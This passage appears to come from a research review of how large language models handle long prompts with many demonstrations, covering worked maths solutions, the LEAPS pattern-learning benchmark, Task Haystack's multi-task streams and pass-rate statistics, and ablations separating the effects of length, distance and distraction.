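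The collapse of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large at 128,000 tokens seems to come from the extra text harming skills the models already had, rather than from a failure to learn. In one example from Zou and colleagues, Llama was asked how many pizzas with two different toppings a customer can order from a list of nine. At 16,000 tokens it gave the correct answer, 36. At 128,000 it miscounted the pairs as 42, doubled that and answered 84. On another problem it wrote the same wrong line 13 times. Harder problems went wrong at shorter lengths than easy ones. Zou and colleagues suspect the cause is too little training on texts that long, since the long texts used to finetune Llama 3.1 averaged about 38,000 tokens. They also wonder whether Qwen2's accuracy stayed level only because the model ignored the extra demonstrations.

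### Demonstrations that show their working

Zou and colleagues saw gains in mathematics only when the demonstrations included the steps as well as the answer. Chung and colleagues studied such worked demonstrations in detail, using mathematics problems and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. They stopped at 128 demonstrations because a worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as a labelled bank request.

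Models without special training in reasoning responded inconsistently to additional demonstrations. Across five random orders of the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.4% on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 57.4% with 90. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, but the rise is hard to trust because its scores varied so much with the order (a standard deviation of 6 points at 90 demonstrations). The larger Llama 3.3 70B also sometimes lost accuracy with more demonstrations.

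Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, did better. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics. For two others, with the demonstrations in their original order, the scores were:

| Task and model | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry: GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Geometry: Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
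| Number theory: GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Number theory: Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| DetectiveQA: GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| DetectiveQA: Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

These gains are smaller and less regular than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry, and Qwen3-14B got worse on the novels.

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn a method from the worked steps. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, the change made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B scored 70.6% on geometry instead of 73.1%, and Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% instead of 67.0%. The correct steps therefore helped somewhat, but most of the improvement remained without them. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B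 gained 9.4 points with the original steps and 8.1 with the mismatched ones. That 1.3-point difference is about as large as the spread that reordering alone produced in the same model on number theory.

Similarly, models did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's, even when their own reached wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 of its own wrong solutions, against 23.6% with the dataset's correct ones. With 90 of its own wrong solutions, it scored 36.1%. Chung and colleagues conclude that a model benefits most from demonstrations it can easily follow. A simpler reading is that these demonstrations mainly set the style of the answer, which would explain why 90 of them helped little more than 16.

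### Choosing and ordering worked demonstrations

Picking the demonstrations most similar to the question helped with bank requests but hurt performance on reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues ranked the training questions by similarity to each test question and built one set from the top of the ranking and another from the bottom. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar set did consistently worse than the least similar set or the original one.

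They trace this to problems that look alike but need different methods. One test question describes a right-angled triangle with sides of 60 and 80, draws a perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side, and asks for the length of one of the two pieces of that side. The search retrieved another problem about right-angled triangles, whose solution halves one length to get the next because the angles are 60 degrees. A model that copies this method gets the wrong answer. Bank requests with similar wording, by contrast, usually have the same label.

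The order of demonstrations also matters more on reasoning tasks, where accuracy varied more between random orders as demonstrations were added. This pattern was less clear when Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with new demonstrations. Between the smallest and largest sets, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, but stayed below 1 point for Qwen3-14B on number theory.

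They then looked for what makes an order good. An embedding model turns each demonstration into a vector eᵢ, so an ordered list becomes a path. At each demonstration the path turns by θᵢ, the angle between the step that arrives (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and the step that leaves (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ). The path's total curvature is the sum of these angles. Orders with less curvature tended to score higher, and the correlation between curvature and score was −0.55 across three kinds of mathematics problem.

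The correlation may simply reflect the benefit of keeping similar demonstrations together, so Chung and colleagues built two orders that both do this, one with gentle turns and one with sharp turns. The gentle order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and four set sizes. Its advantage over the original order was less reliable. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, it was 5.4 points with 64 demonstrations and 0.2 points with 128. Even with reordering, accuracy was higher with 16 demonstrations (81.2%) than with 128 (76.0%).

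### Learning a pattern that is new in every prompt

Bank requests and competition problems may have appeared in a model's training data. The *LEAPS* benchmark (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that avoid this overlap. It tested 30 models, including several released in 2026, on recall, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out the current state after a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. Pattern learning means inferring from many observations how something behaves and then predicting a new case.

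In one pattern-learning task, the model has to imitate the person who ranks papers submitted to a conference. The program that writes the prompt gives this imaginary chair five hidden weights between 0 and 1, one each for novelty, significance, soundness, presentation and reproducibility. Every paper has five reviews, written in stock phrases that each correspond to a score from 1 to 5. The chair's value for a paper is its average score on each quality times the weight for that quality, added up:

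value = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

Suppose the chair's weights for the five scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. A paper with average scores of 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 has a weighted score of 8.2, and one with 2, 4, 3, 5 and 3 has 6.4. The chair prefers the first, although the second has the higher unweighted total. The prompt shows past rankings and their reviews but not the weights, then asks the model to rank new papers. Each past ranking narrows down what the weights could be. No passage contains the answer, and the model can't recall it from training because every prompt has its own weights.

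In other tasks, the model must predict the next move of a simulated rock-paper-scissors player with a fixed habit, or of a top chess player in a position that doesn't appear in any of the games in the prompt. In all of them, more observations should make a good prediction easier.

Most models kept their recall as prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, went from 100% to 99.1%. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the exceptions, falling from 97.9% at 64,000 tokens to 37.8% at 128,000, the same length at which Zou and colleagues saw it collapse.

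For the other two abilities, Yen and colleagues report individual models' scores as z-scores. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above a dataset's average across all models and lengths, and each score below is an average over six datasets. The naive strategy is to make a reasonable guess without studying the prompt, for example by leaving the papers in the order given.

| Ability and model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
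|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern learning: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Naive strategy | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| State tracking: GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
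| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| Naive strategy | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

Accuracy clearly declines on state tracking. On pattern learning, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash improve at moderate lengths, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly declines, and Opus 4.8 barely changes. Yen and colleagues describe strong models as rising and then falling on pattern learning, which is true of only some of them.

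Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Yen and colleagues tested the commercial models on only 50 questions per dataset. In two of the six pattern-learning datasets, the task is to predict which of five ranges a market price will move into. Guessing gets about 20% right, and the average over all models and lengths was 23%. Chance variation on those two datasets alone can shift a commercial model's average by about 0.2, as much as several of the rises in the table. The falls are uncertain too. The naive strategy also declines, partly because longer prompts in the ranking task include more papers to rank, and this accounts for about half of the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol.

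The models still failed to get the improvement that additional observations make possible. Reasoning training did not help either, contrary to the results of Chung and colleagues. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored −0.44 on pattern learning, while the base version, without that training, scored 0.44. Some reasoning models used up their allowance of 16,000 extra tokens before answering. Others settled on a rule too early. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, based its rule on two examples in which the answer was the last number in the row and ignored the rest. Extra reasoning may have helped in mathematics and hurt in pattern learning because a worked mathematics solution shows its method, whereas the chair's weights can be inferred only from many rankings taken together.

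### Which tasks tolerate long sets of demonstrations

Long sets of demonstrations are safest when the answer is short and a few similar demonstrations are enough to determine it. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the deletion tests by Zou and colleagues and the restricted-attention tests by Bertsch and colleagues support it using different methods. But some models lose accuracy on such tasks when the prompt gets very long.

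The case against using many demonstrations on tasks other than classification is weaker. Most tests with many demonstrations had covered classification, which prompted *MIR-Bench*, a benchmark in which models infer a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The studies of other tasks also changed several things at once. Worked solutions are longer than labelled requests, so the same number of demonstrations fills far more of the prompt, and a long answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), padding a prompt first raised accuracy and then pushed it below that of a prompt with no demonstrations, so length itself can lower accuracy. Isolating the effect of the kind of task would require demonstrations and answers of equal length across tasks, which none of these studies had.

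## What happens when one prompt holds many different tasks?

Most open models of 2024 classified less accurately when a task's demonstrations appeared among those of 15 other tasks than when the prompt held that task alone. The loss grew as every task received more demonstrations, mainly because the extra demonstrations helped much less in the 16-task prompt than in the single-task prompt. The strongest commercial models lost no accuracy on average. These results come from Task Haystack, a test that Xu and colleagues built from task streams, and their scoring method accounts for part of the pattern.

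### How the stream is built

Xu and colleagues illustrate the prompt with an example containing three tasks. It starts with an instruction to decide whether a text message is spam, followed by labelled messages. It then gives an instruction and labelled texts for judging whether a text is humorous, and an instruction and labelled tweets for sorting tweets by emotion. To test the humour task, the researchers repeat its instruction word for word at the end of the prompt and add a new, unlabelled text. The model has to connect the repeated instruction with the demonstrations that followed it the first time.

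Written out for n tasks in a random order, the prediction for task i is

ŷ = LM(x_test | p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₙ ⊕ dᵢ)

where each p is one task's block, made of its instruction and demonstrations, and dᵢ is the repeated instruction. Every task in the stream takes its turn as the tested one. The single-task prompt is just pᵢ and the test input. The comparison has one small flaw. In the stream, the instruction appears a second time right before the question, which the single-task prompt lacks, and this may help the stream a little.

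The main test uses 16 of the pool's 64 English classification tasks, including spotting clickbait, puns, boasts, logical fallacies and fake news about COVID-19. To read an answer, Xu and colleagues take the model's 100 most probable next tokens and look for the ones that begin a valid label of the tested task. A label from another task therefore never counts as the answer, and a model can't fail by phrasing its answer badly. Bad phrasing probably caused some of the zeros in LongICLBench.

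They tested 14 models. Eleven were open, with 6 to 70 billion weights: Mistral-7B, FILM-7B (Mistral-7B trained further to use long texts), five versions of Meta's Llama, three sizes of Yi and Cohere's Command-R. The other three were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

ICL results vary with the choice and order of examples, so the experiments used five random orders of the tasks and five random samples of demonstrations for each task. With 16 tasks, this gave 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 stream accuracies per model and prompt length. Each accuracy was measured on 100 test inputs, so one input changes it by one percentage point. Running more would have taken a lot of time and money. A stream of 64 tasks took about 20 hours on one GPU with a seven-billion-parameter model, and the runs on OpenAI's models cost about $8,000.

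### The pass rate

A case is one task in one of the five orders. It yields five stream accuracies, one for each sample of demonstrations, and five single-task accuracies from the same samples. Xu and colleagues compare the two sets with a paired t-test, which asks whether the average difference is large compared with how much the differences vary:

t = d̄ ÷ (s ÷ √5)

Here d̄ is the mean of the five losses and s is their standard deviation. With five pairs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if |t| is above 2.78. The model fails the case if the stream accuracy is significantly lower, and passes otherwise.

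Suppose a model scores 4, 3, 5, 3 and 3 points lower with the stream in the five samples. The mean loss is 3.6, the standard deviation is 0.89, and t = 3.6 ÷ 0.40 = 9.0, so the model fails. On another task the losses are 10, −2, 6, −1 and 5, where a negative loss means that the model scored higher with the stream. The mean is again 3.6, but the standard deviation is 5.0 and t = 3.6 ÷ 2.25 = 1.6, so the model passes.

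A pass therefore means only that five samples were too few to establish a loss. A model fails only if its mean loss is at least 1.24 times the standard deviation. If losses typically vary by 3 points between samples, the test will miss a real loss of 3 points more often than not. A model whose accuracy varies more between samples will tend to pass more often than a steadier one with the same average loss.

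The pass rate is the share of cases a model passes. Testing 16 tasks in five orders gives 80 cases, so a pass rate of 47.5% means the model passed 38 of them.

### More demonstrations for every task

In the first test, Xu and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations for each of the 16 tasks from one to eight per class.

| Model | Single-task accuracy, 1 shot | 8 shots | Stream accuracy, 1 shot | 8 shots | Pass rate, 1 shot | 8 shots |
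|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.9 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 47.5 |
| FILM-7B | 76.7 | 80.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 55.0 |
| Command-R, 35B | 73.0 | 80.5 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 81.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, long-window version | 79.1 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, 80,000-token version | 47.6 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 76.3 |
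| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.0 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 88.8 |

Mistral-7B's pass rate fell at every step, from 91.2% to 73.8%, 67.5% and 47.5%. It fell because the baseline, the model's accuracy with the same demonstrations but without the other tasks, rose from 73.9% to 80.3%, while its stream accuracy barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.2%. The stream kept the model from benefiting from the extra demonstrations, but its accuracy did not collapse as the prompt got longer.

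Most of the other open models followed the same pattern. Ten of them could process the longest stream, and on average they gained 5.9 points in single-task accuracy between one and eight shots but only 1.1 points in stream accuracy. On average, the stream lowered their accuracy by 0.9 points at one shot, about 2.5 at two, 3.9 at four and 5.7 at eight. At eight shots, eight of the ten had pass rates below 60%.

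The scores don't show why the extra demonstrations help so little, because at least two explanations would keep accuracy flat. A model might fail to use the demonstrations when other tasks surround them, or it might use them but lose about as much accuracy from the much larger amount of new material for the other 15 tasks.

On average, GPT-4o did better inside the stream than outside it at every number of shots, but it failed nine of the 80 cases at eight shots and 15 at two. Its gains on some tasks outweighed its losses on others. Averaged over one, two, four and eight shots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both passed 85% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B, the best open model, passed 80%.

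A high pass rate can also come from a poor baseline. The Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token context window passed every case at one and two shots because it did badly when given only one task's demonstrations. In the stream, its one-shot accuracy rose by 12.4 points, but it was still among the least accurate models in the test. Xu and colleagues suggest the cause is that its developers never tuned it to follow instructions.

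Instruction tuning can raise a model's single-task accuracy but lower its pass rate. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the plain version on single tasks (86.9% against 85.2% at eight shots) and about equal in the stream (83.2% against 83.3%), yet it passed 67.5% of cases, compared with 80% for the plain version. Its lower pass rate reflects a larger drop from a higher single-task accuracy, not worse accuracy on long prompts. Pass rates are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies.

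### Eighty tests with five samples each

Some failures will be due to chance. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a stream that has no effect would still look significantly worse in 2.5% of cases, or two of 80. That hardly matters for Mistral-7B's 42 failures, but it could account for two of GPT-4o's nine.

Xu and colleagues tried two standard corrections for running many tests at once and dropped both. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Over 80 tests, t would have to exceed about 9.7 for a loss to count as a failure, so even the steady loss of 4, 3, 5, 3 and 3 points would pass. They concluded that this would overstate the pass rates. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sets its threshold from the whole batch of results, so whether a model fails one case would depend on its results in the others, which makes comparisons between models unfair.

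They also expected the corrections to leave their qualitative conclusions unchanged, which seems right for the weaker open models. Small differences between models are less reliable because the 80 cases are not independent. The five orders of a task share the same samples of demonstrations and the same five baseline scores, so a high baseline makes the task harder to pass in all five orders. If the orders always agreed, Mistral-7B's pass rate of 47.5% would rest on only 16 independent results, with a standard error of about 12 points. If the orders were fully independent, the standard error would be about 6 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, so the gap between the pass rates of Llama 3 70B (51.2%) and Yi-34B (53.8%) is too small to show which model is better.

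Adding demonstrations can also lower the pass rate without increasing the accuracy loss. The stream lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 6.2 points at one shot per class and 6.0 at eight, but the model's pass rate fell from 68.8% to 51.2%. A likely reason is that accuracy varies less between samples when each contains more demonstrations, which makes a steady loss easier to detect with a t-test. Bertsch and colleagues similarly found that reshuffling longer prompts changed predictions less. Some of the decline in the table is therefore probably due to a more sensitive test, though this can't explain Mistral-7B's change from a slight gain to a loss of 6.1 points.

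### More tasks in the stream

The second test kept two demonstrations per class and raised the number of tasks from 8 to 64. Only the open models took part.

| Model and measure | 8 tasks | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: single-task accuracy | 76.4 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 70.6 |
| stream accuracy | 78.9 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| pass rate | 80.0 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: single-task accuracy | 81.5 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
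| stream accuracy | 78.2 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| pass rate | 77.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 75.3 |
| Yi-6B: single-task accuracy | 72.0 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
| stream accuracy | 54.4 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 55.7 |
| pass rate | 50.0 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| Yi-34B: single-task accuracy | 66.1 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| stream accuracy | 70.7 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| pass rate | 87.5 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 59.4 |

Pass rates did not fall steadily as tasks were added. Yi-34B's dropped after eight tasks and then stayed level, Yi-6B's rose, and Llama 3.1 70B's stayed within five points throughout. Each column averages over a different set of tasks, and Xu and colleagues warn that accuracies and pass rates in different columns are not directly comparable. These results therefore do not show that a model can take on any number of tasks without doing worse.

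In the single-task rows, Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.6% between 16 and 64 tasks. A single-task prompt contains nothing from the other tasks, so adding tasks to the stream cannot have caused this drop. The 48 added tasks must be harder for the model, or at least harder to learn from two demonstrations per class. Its stream accuracy fell by a similar amount over the same range, which would look like interference between tasks without the single-task results for comparison.

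Within one column, single-task and stream accuracy cover the same tasks, so the difference between them is a fair measure of the loss. Averaged over the eleven models, the loss was 2.2 points with 8 tasks, 3.0 with 16, 3.2 with 32 and 2.3 with 64. The 32-task average includes an odd result from Llama 3 70B, which scored 61.6% in the stream against 76.0% on the tasks individually. Its pass rate was higher than it had been for 16 tasks. Without that result, the average loss for 32 tasks is 2.1 points.

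The flat losses still do not show what happens to one task as others are added. The added tasks might lose less than the original ones, for instance because the models learned little about them from two demonstrations, and this would hide a growing loss on the original tasks. A cleaner design would include the same eight tasks in every stream and report only their scores.

Comparing the two tests suggests that the number of tokens doesn't drive the loss. The ten models that could take 16 tasks at eight shots (about 32,000 tokens) lost 5.7 points, but the same ten lost only 1.9 with 64 tasks at two shots (about 25,000 tokens). Xu and colleagues likewise suspect that the smaller number of shots explains the higher pass rates in the second test. With two demonstrations per class, the single-task prompt has a smaller advantage to lose when other tasks are added. The mixture of tasks also differs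 between the tests, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

### Which tasks suffer

A stream can remove the benefit of demonstrations only on tasks where they helped. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the 16 tasks for each model by whether single-task accuracy was significantly better with four demonstrations per class than with one. They call the tasks that improved "ICL-effective". Mistral-7B had only five such tasks, and it passed 36.0% of the cases on them, compared with 81.8% on the other eleven. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 40.0% and 90.0%. Ten of the twelve models in this comparison did worse on their ICL-effective tasks than on the others.

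GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions. It passed 96.7% of the cases on its six ICL-effective tasks and 76.0% on the rest, so in the stream it nearly always retained what it had learned from the demonstrations.

The four-shot accuracies that decide whether a task is ICL-effective are also the baseline for the pass rate. A task whose four-shot scores were high by luck is more likely to enter the group, and its baseline is then too high. This lowers the group's pass rate even if the stream doesn't especially harm these tasks. It probably explains only part of a gap as wide as Mistral-7B's. Using a separate set of samples to choose the tasks would have avoided this bias.

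If the gap is mostly real, the overall pass rates overstate most models' performance, as Xu and colleagues point out, because most passes are easy ones. A task can count as ICL-ineffective either because the model saw the dataset in training and needs no examples, or because the task is so hard that the model performs badly with and without the stream. Xu and colleagues ask anyone who uses Task Haystack to report the two groups separately and to disclose whether the model's training data included similar streams.

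Failures depended more on the task than on the order of the tasks. In the 16-task stream at eight shots, Mistral-7B failed at sorting news and spotting insincere questions in all five orders, but passed on two widely used datasets, BoolQ and Yahoo Answers topics. With 64 tasks at two shots, it failed in 24.4% of cases. If those failures had been spread at random, fewer than one task in a thousand would have failed in all five orders, but this was the second most common outcome on the paper's chart of results per task. The shared baseline scores explain some of this agreement across orders, but hardly all of it.

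The vulnerable tasks differ from model to model. In the stream, Mistral-7B often did significantly better at spotting boasts, while FILM-7B always failed on that task, although the two models share an origin. Both always failed on insincere questions, where GPT-4o often improved. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations, which they could not test. The models may have trained on some of the datasets, or the stream may change how likely a model is to pick each label, which would help on one task and hurt on another.

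### Tasks that help one another

The t-test is two-sided, so it also detects cases where the stream is significantly better. FILM-7B had many such cases when the stream held one demonstration per class, and when the tested task came last of the 16. All the other tasks come before the last one, so its gains would be forward transfer.

A cleaner sign of positive transfer comes from deleting the tested task's own block from the stream. For Mistral-7B, with 16 tasks and four shots per class, the accuracies were:

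| What the prompt held besides the instruction and test input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 68.1% |
| the 15 other tasks | 71.5% |
| all 16 tasks | 74.8% |
| the task's own demonstrations only | 78.6% |

Demonstrations of 15 unrelated tasks raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.4 points. The task's own demonstrations added 10.5 points when used alone, but only 3.3 when combined with the other 15 blocks. The model therefore still used the task's own demonstrations in the stream, but gained less than a third as much from them. Part of the drop is overlap, since both kinds of demonstration can teach the question-and-answer layout. Overlap can't explain the whole drop, because the full stream contains everything in the single-task prompt and still scored lower. With 64 tasks and two demonstrations each, deleting the task's own block made almost no difference to Mistral-7B's accuracy, so the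 model seems to have gained nothing from those demonstrations.

Gemini 1.5 Flash gained up to 8.9 points from the stream on a second set of 16 tasks, built from permissively licensed datasets. When each task was prompted alone, accuracy fell from 74.6% at one shot per class to 68.3% at eight. In the stream, it was 76.5% and 77.2%. Including the other tasks prevented the decline, but nobody has explained why accuracy fell in the single-task prompts. Xu and colleagues call their evidence of positive transfer initial and invite a more rigorous study.

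### Mixing the demonstrations

The standard stream groups each task's demonstrations under one instruction, but real conversations and work logs are seldom organized that way. In a preliminary experiment with 16 tasks and four shots per class, Xu and colleagues put the matching instruction before every demonstration and shuffled the demonstrations of all tasks together.

| Model | Own demonstrations only | Stream in blocks | Stream interleaved |
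|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.6% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| FILM-7B | 79.6% | 75.4% | 74.7% |

Interleaving lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by another 2.7 points and FILM-7B's by another 0.7. The paper's interpretation is that scattered demonstrations are harder to locate, and the result is consistent with that. But repeating the instruction before each demonstration also makes the prompt longer, and the experiment covers only two related models at one length, so it can't show how much of the extra loss comes from the scattering.

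This result is the reverse of what happens within a single task, where mixing demonstrations with different labels helps and grouping them by label can lower accuracy by more than 40 points. Both findings can be true because demonstrations with different labels illustrate the same rule by contrast, whereas a demonstration of spam detection gives no information about what counts as humour.

### Models since 2024

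On the set with permissive licences, the newest models that Xu and colleagues tested were GPT-4o-mini and two small versions of Llama 3.2, all from 2024. GPT-4o-mini passed 80% to 85% of cases at every number of shots, and at eight shots its accuracy was slightly higher on the stream than on single tasks. Also at eight shots, the Llama 3.2 with one billion weights scored 12.7 points lower on the stream than on single tasks, while the version with three billion scored 0.7 points higher.

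There appear to be no published runs of Task Haystack on models from 2025 or 2026. The pass rates above are for models that their developers have since replaced, and today's leading models may well pass nearly every case at 32,000 tokens. Some recent work on switching between tasks instead uses small models that researchers can train themselves, as in the regression experiments in *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026).

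The closest test of current models uses agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks both in separate fresh sessions and one after another in a single session that kept the whole history. Some tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent fixes reported problems in real software, with up to 40 in a row from the same project. Others came from GAIA2, where the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone, with up to 20 in a row. Comparing the single session with fresh sessions corresponds to comparing stream accuracy with single-task accuracy.

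An agent's history differs from a prompt of many demonstrated tasks. It holds the agent's own earlier work instead of labelled demonstrations, and the agent never has to return to an early task and apply a rule it learned there. Earlier tasks can also help with later ones, since knowledge of a project's code carries over from one repair to the next.

Averaged over three settings, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 points of its results in fresh sessions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. The three models had scored within 3.4 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro in fresh sessions, so their ability on single tasks did not predict which would lose the most.

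GPT-5.4, like GPT-4o in Task Haystack, had losses that its average did not show. Its average success on SWE-Bench Pro changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Froger and colleagues found that this share fell in eight of nine combinations of model and setting.

The agents normally had a window of 200,000 tokens, and the software summarised older history when the window filled up. With a million-token window on SWE-Bench Pro, which let sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of unsummarised history, all three models did worse. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1.

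## Is the loss caused by length, by distance or by distraction?

Length, distance and distraction can each lower accuracy, but how much each contributes differs between models, and no experiment has yet cleanly separated their contributions to the loss in a task stream. A stream makes the prompt longer, moves a task's demonstrations away from the question, and surrounds them with material about other tasks. These changes happen together, so comparing a stream with a single-task prompt can't separate their effects.

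Xu and colleagues therefore built further versions of the prompt, each with only some of these changes. They tested Mistral-7B and FILM-7B on these prompts with 16 tasks and four demonstrations per class, or about 16,000 tokens.

### Seven versions of one prompt

In the table, Baseline is the single-task prompt and Recall is the ordinary stream.

| Condition | Text before the test input | Long prompt | Irrelevant text | Task's own block beside the test input | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
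|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the task's block | no | no | yes | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Random | essays by Paul Graham, then the block | yes | yes | yes | below Baseline | below Baseline |
| Repeat | many copies of the block | yes | no | yes | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Recall | the 16-task stream | yes | yes | no | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Replay | the stream, then the block again | yes | yes | yes | 76.4 | 78.3 |
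| Remove | the stream without the block | yes | yes | no block at all | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Paraphrase | the stream, with the final instruction reworded | yes | yes | no | below Recall | below Recall |

Random and Repeat prompts are about as long as the stream. In Random, accuracy fell even though the demonstrations were right next to the test input, so a long prompt can lower accuracy without any distance between the two. Random can't separate the effect of length from that of irrelevant text, because the essays add both.

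### Splitting the gap

The stream costs Mistral-7B 3.8 points (78.6 − 74.8) and FILM-7B 4.2 points (79.6 − 75.4). Going from Baseline to Recall by way of Repeat and Replay changes roughly one property at a time:

Baseline − Recall = (Baseline − Repeat) + (Repeat − Replay) + (Replay − Recall)

Repeat lengthens the prompt without adding anything irrelevant, so its drop in accuracy from Baseline should show the effect of length. Replay replaces the extra copies with other tasks, which should show the effect of distraction. Recall removes the block next to the test input, which should show the effect of distance.

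- Mistral-7B: 3.8 = 1.3 (length) + 0.9 (distraction) + 1.6 (distance)
- FILM-7B: 4.2 = 3.1 (length) − 1.8 (distraction) + 2.9 (distance)

Xu and colleagues compare the conditions in pairs and don't add them up like this. Adding them up is risky, as FILM-7B's negative term shows. The term implies that distraction helped, because FILM-7B did better with 15 other tasks in the prompt than with extra copies of the right one. The other tasks probably didn't teach it anything useful, since it scored 71.3% in Remove, where the prompt holds only other tasks, and 71.1% with no demonstrations. More likely, repeating the right task lowered accuracy apart from any effect of length, in which case 3.1 points overstates the effect of length.

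The distance term has problems too. Replay adds a second copy of the block while keeping the original, so its gain of 1.6 or 2.9 points may partly come from showing the demonstrations twice. Moving the block instead of copying it would have been a cleaner test. Task order is also random, so some blocks in Recall are already near the end, and the average gain probably understates the accuracy lost to distance for early blocks.

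Xu and colleagues conclude that recency bias explains about half of the gap. The calculated share is 42% for Mistral-7B and 69% for FILM-7B. These percentages are based on differences of a few points, without error bars, in two related models. They support the view that distance isn't the whole cause, but they are too rough to show how much each cause contributes.

### Finding the task by its wording

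Deleting the tested task's block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for FILM-7B and 3.3 points for Mistral-7B, compared with the full stream. Both models must therefore be using demonstrations that appear thousands of tokens before the question.

Paraphrase suggests how models find the right block. The standard stream ends by repeating the block's instruction word for word, so a model can locate the block by matching text. Paraphrase rewords the instruction, so a block that begins "Decide whether this message is spam" might be followed, many tasks later, by "Is this text junk mail?" Accuracy was lower in Paraphrase than in Recall. Xu and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on matching the wording and less on understanding the instruction.

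That reading is plausible, but none of the seven conditions uses the reworded instruction in a single-task prompt. Some of the drop could come from the new wording itself, or from its mismatch with the wording in the block, and would then occur even without other tasks. But if models rely mainly on matching the wording, the standard test is easier than most real uses, because people rarely repeat a request in exactly the same words.

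With 64 tasks and two demonstrations per class, the differences between the conditions shrank. For Mistral-7B, both the gain from replaying the block and the loss from deleting it disappeared. Distance can't have hurt the model there, since demonstrations right beside the test input didn't help either. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of demonstrations, because the model learns less from two per class. FILM-7B's results followed the same general pattern as with 16 tasks.

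### Copies of the same demonstrations

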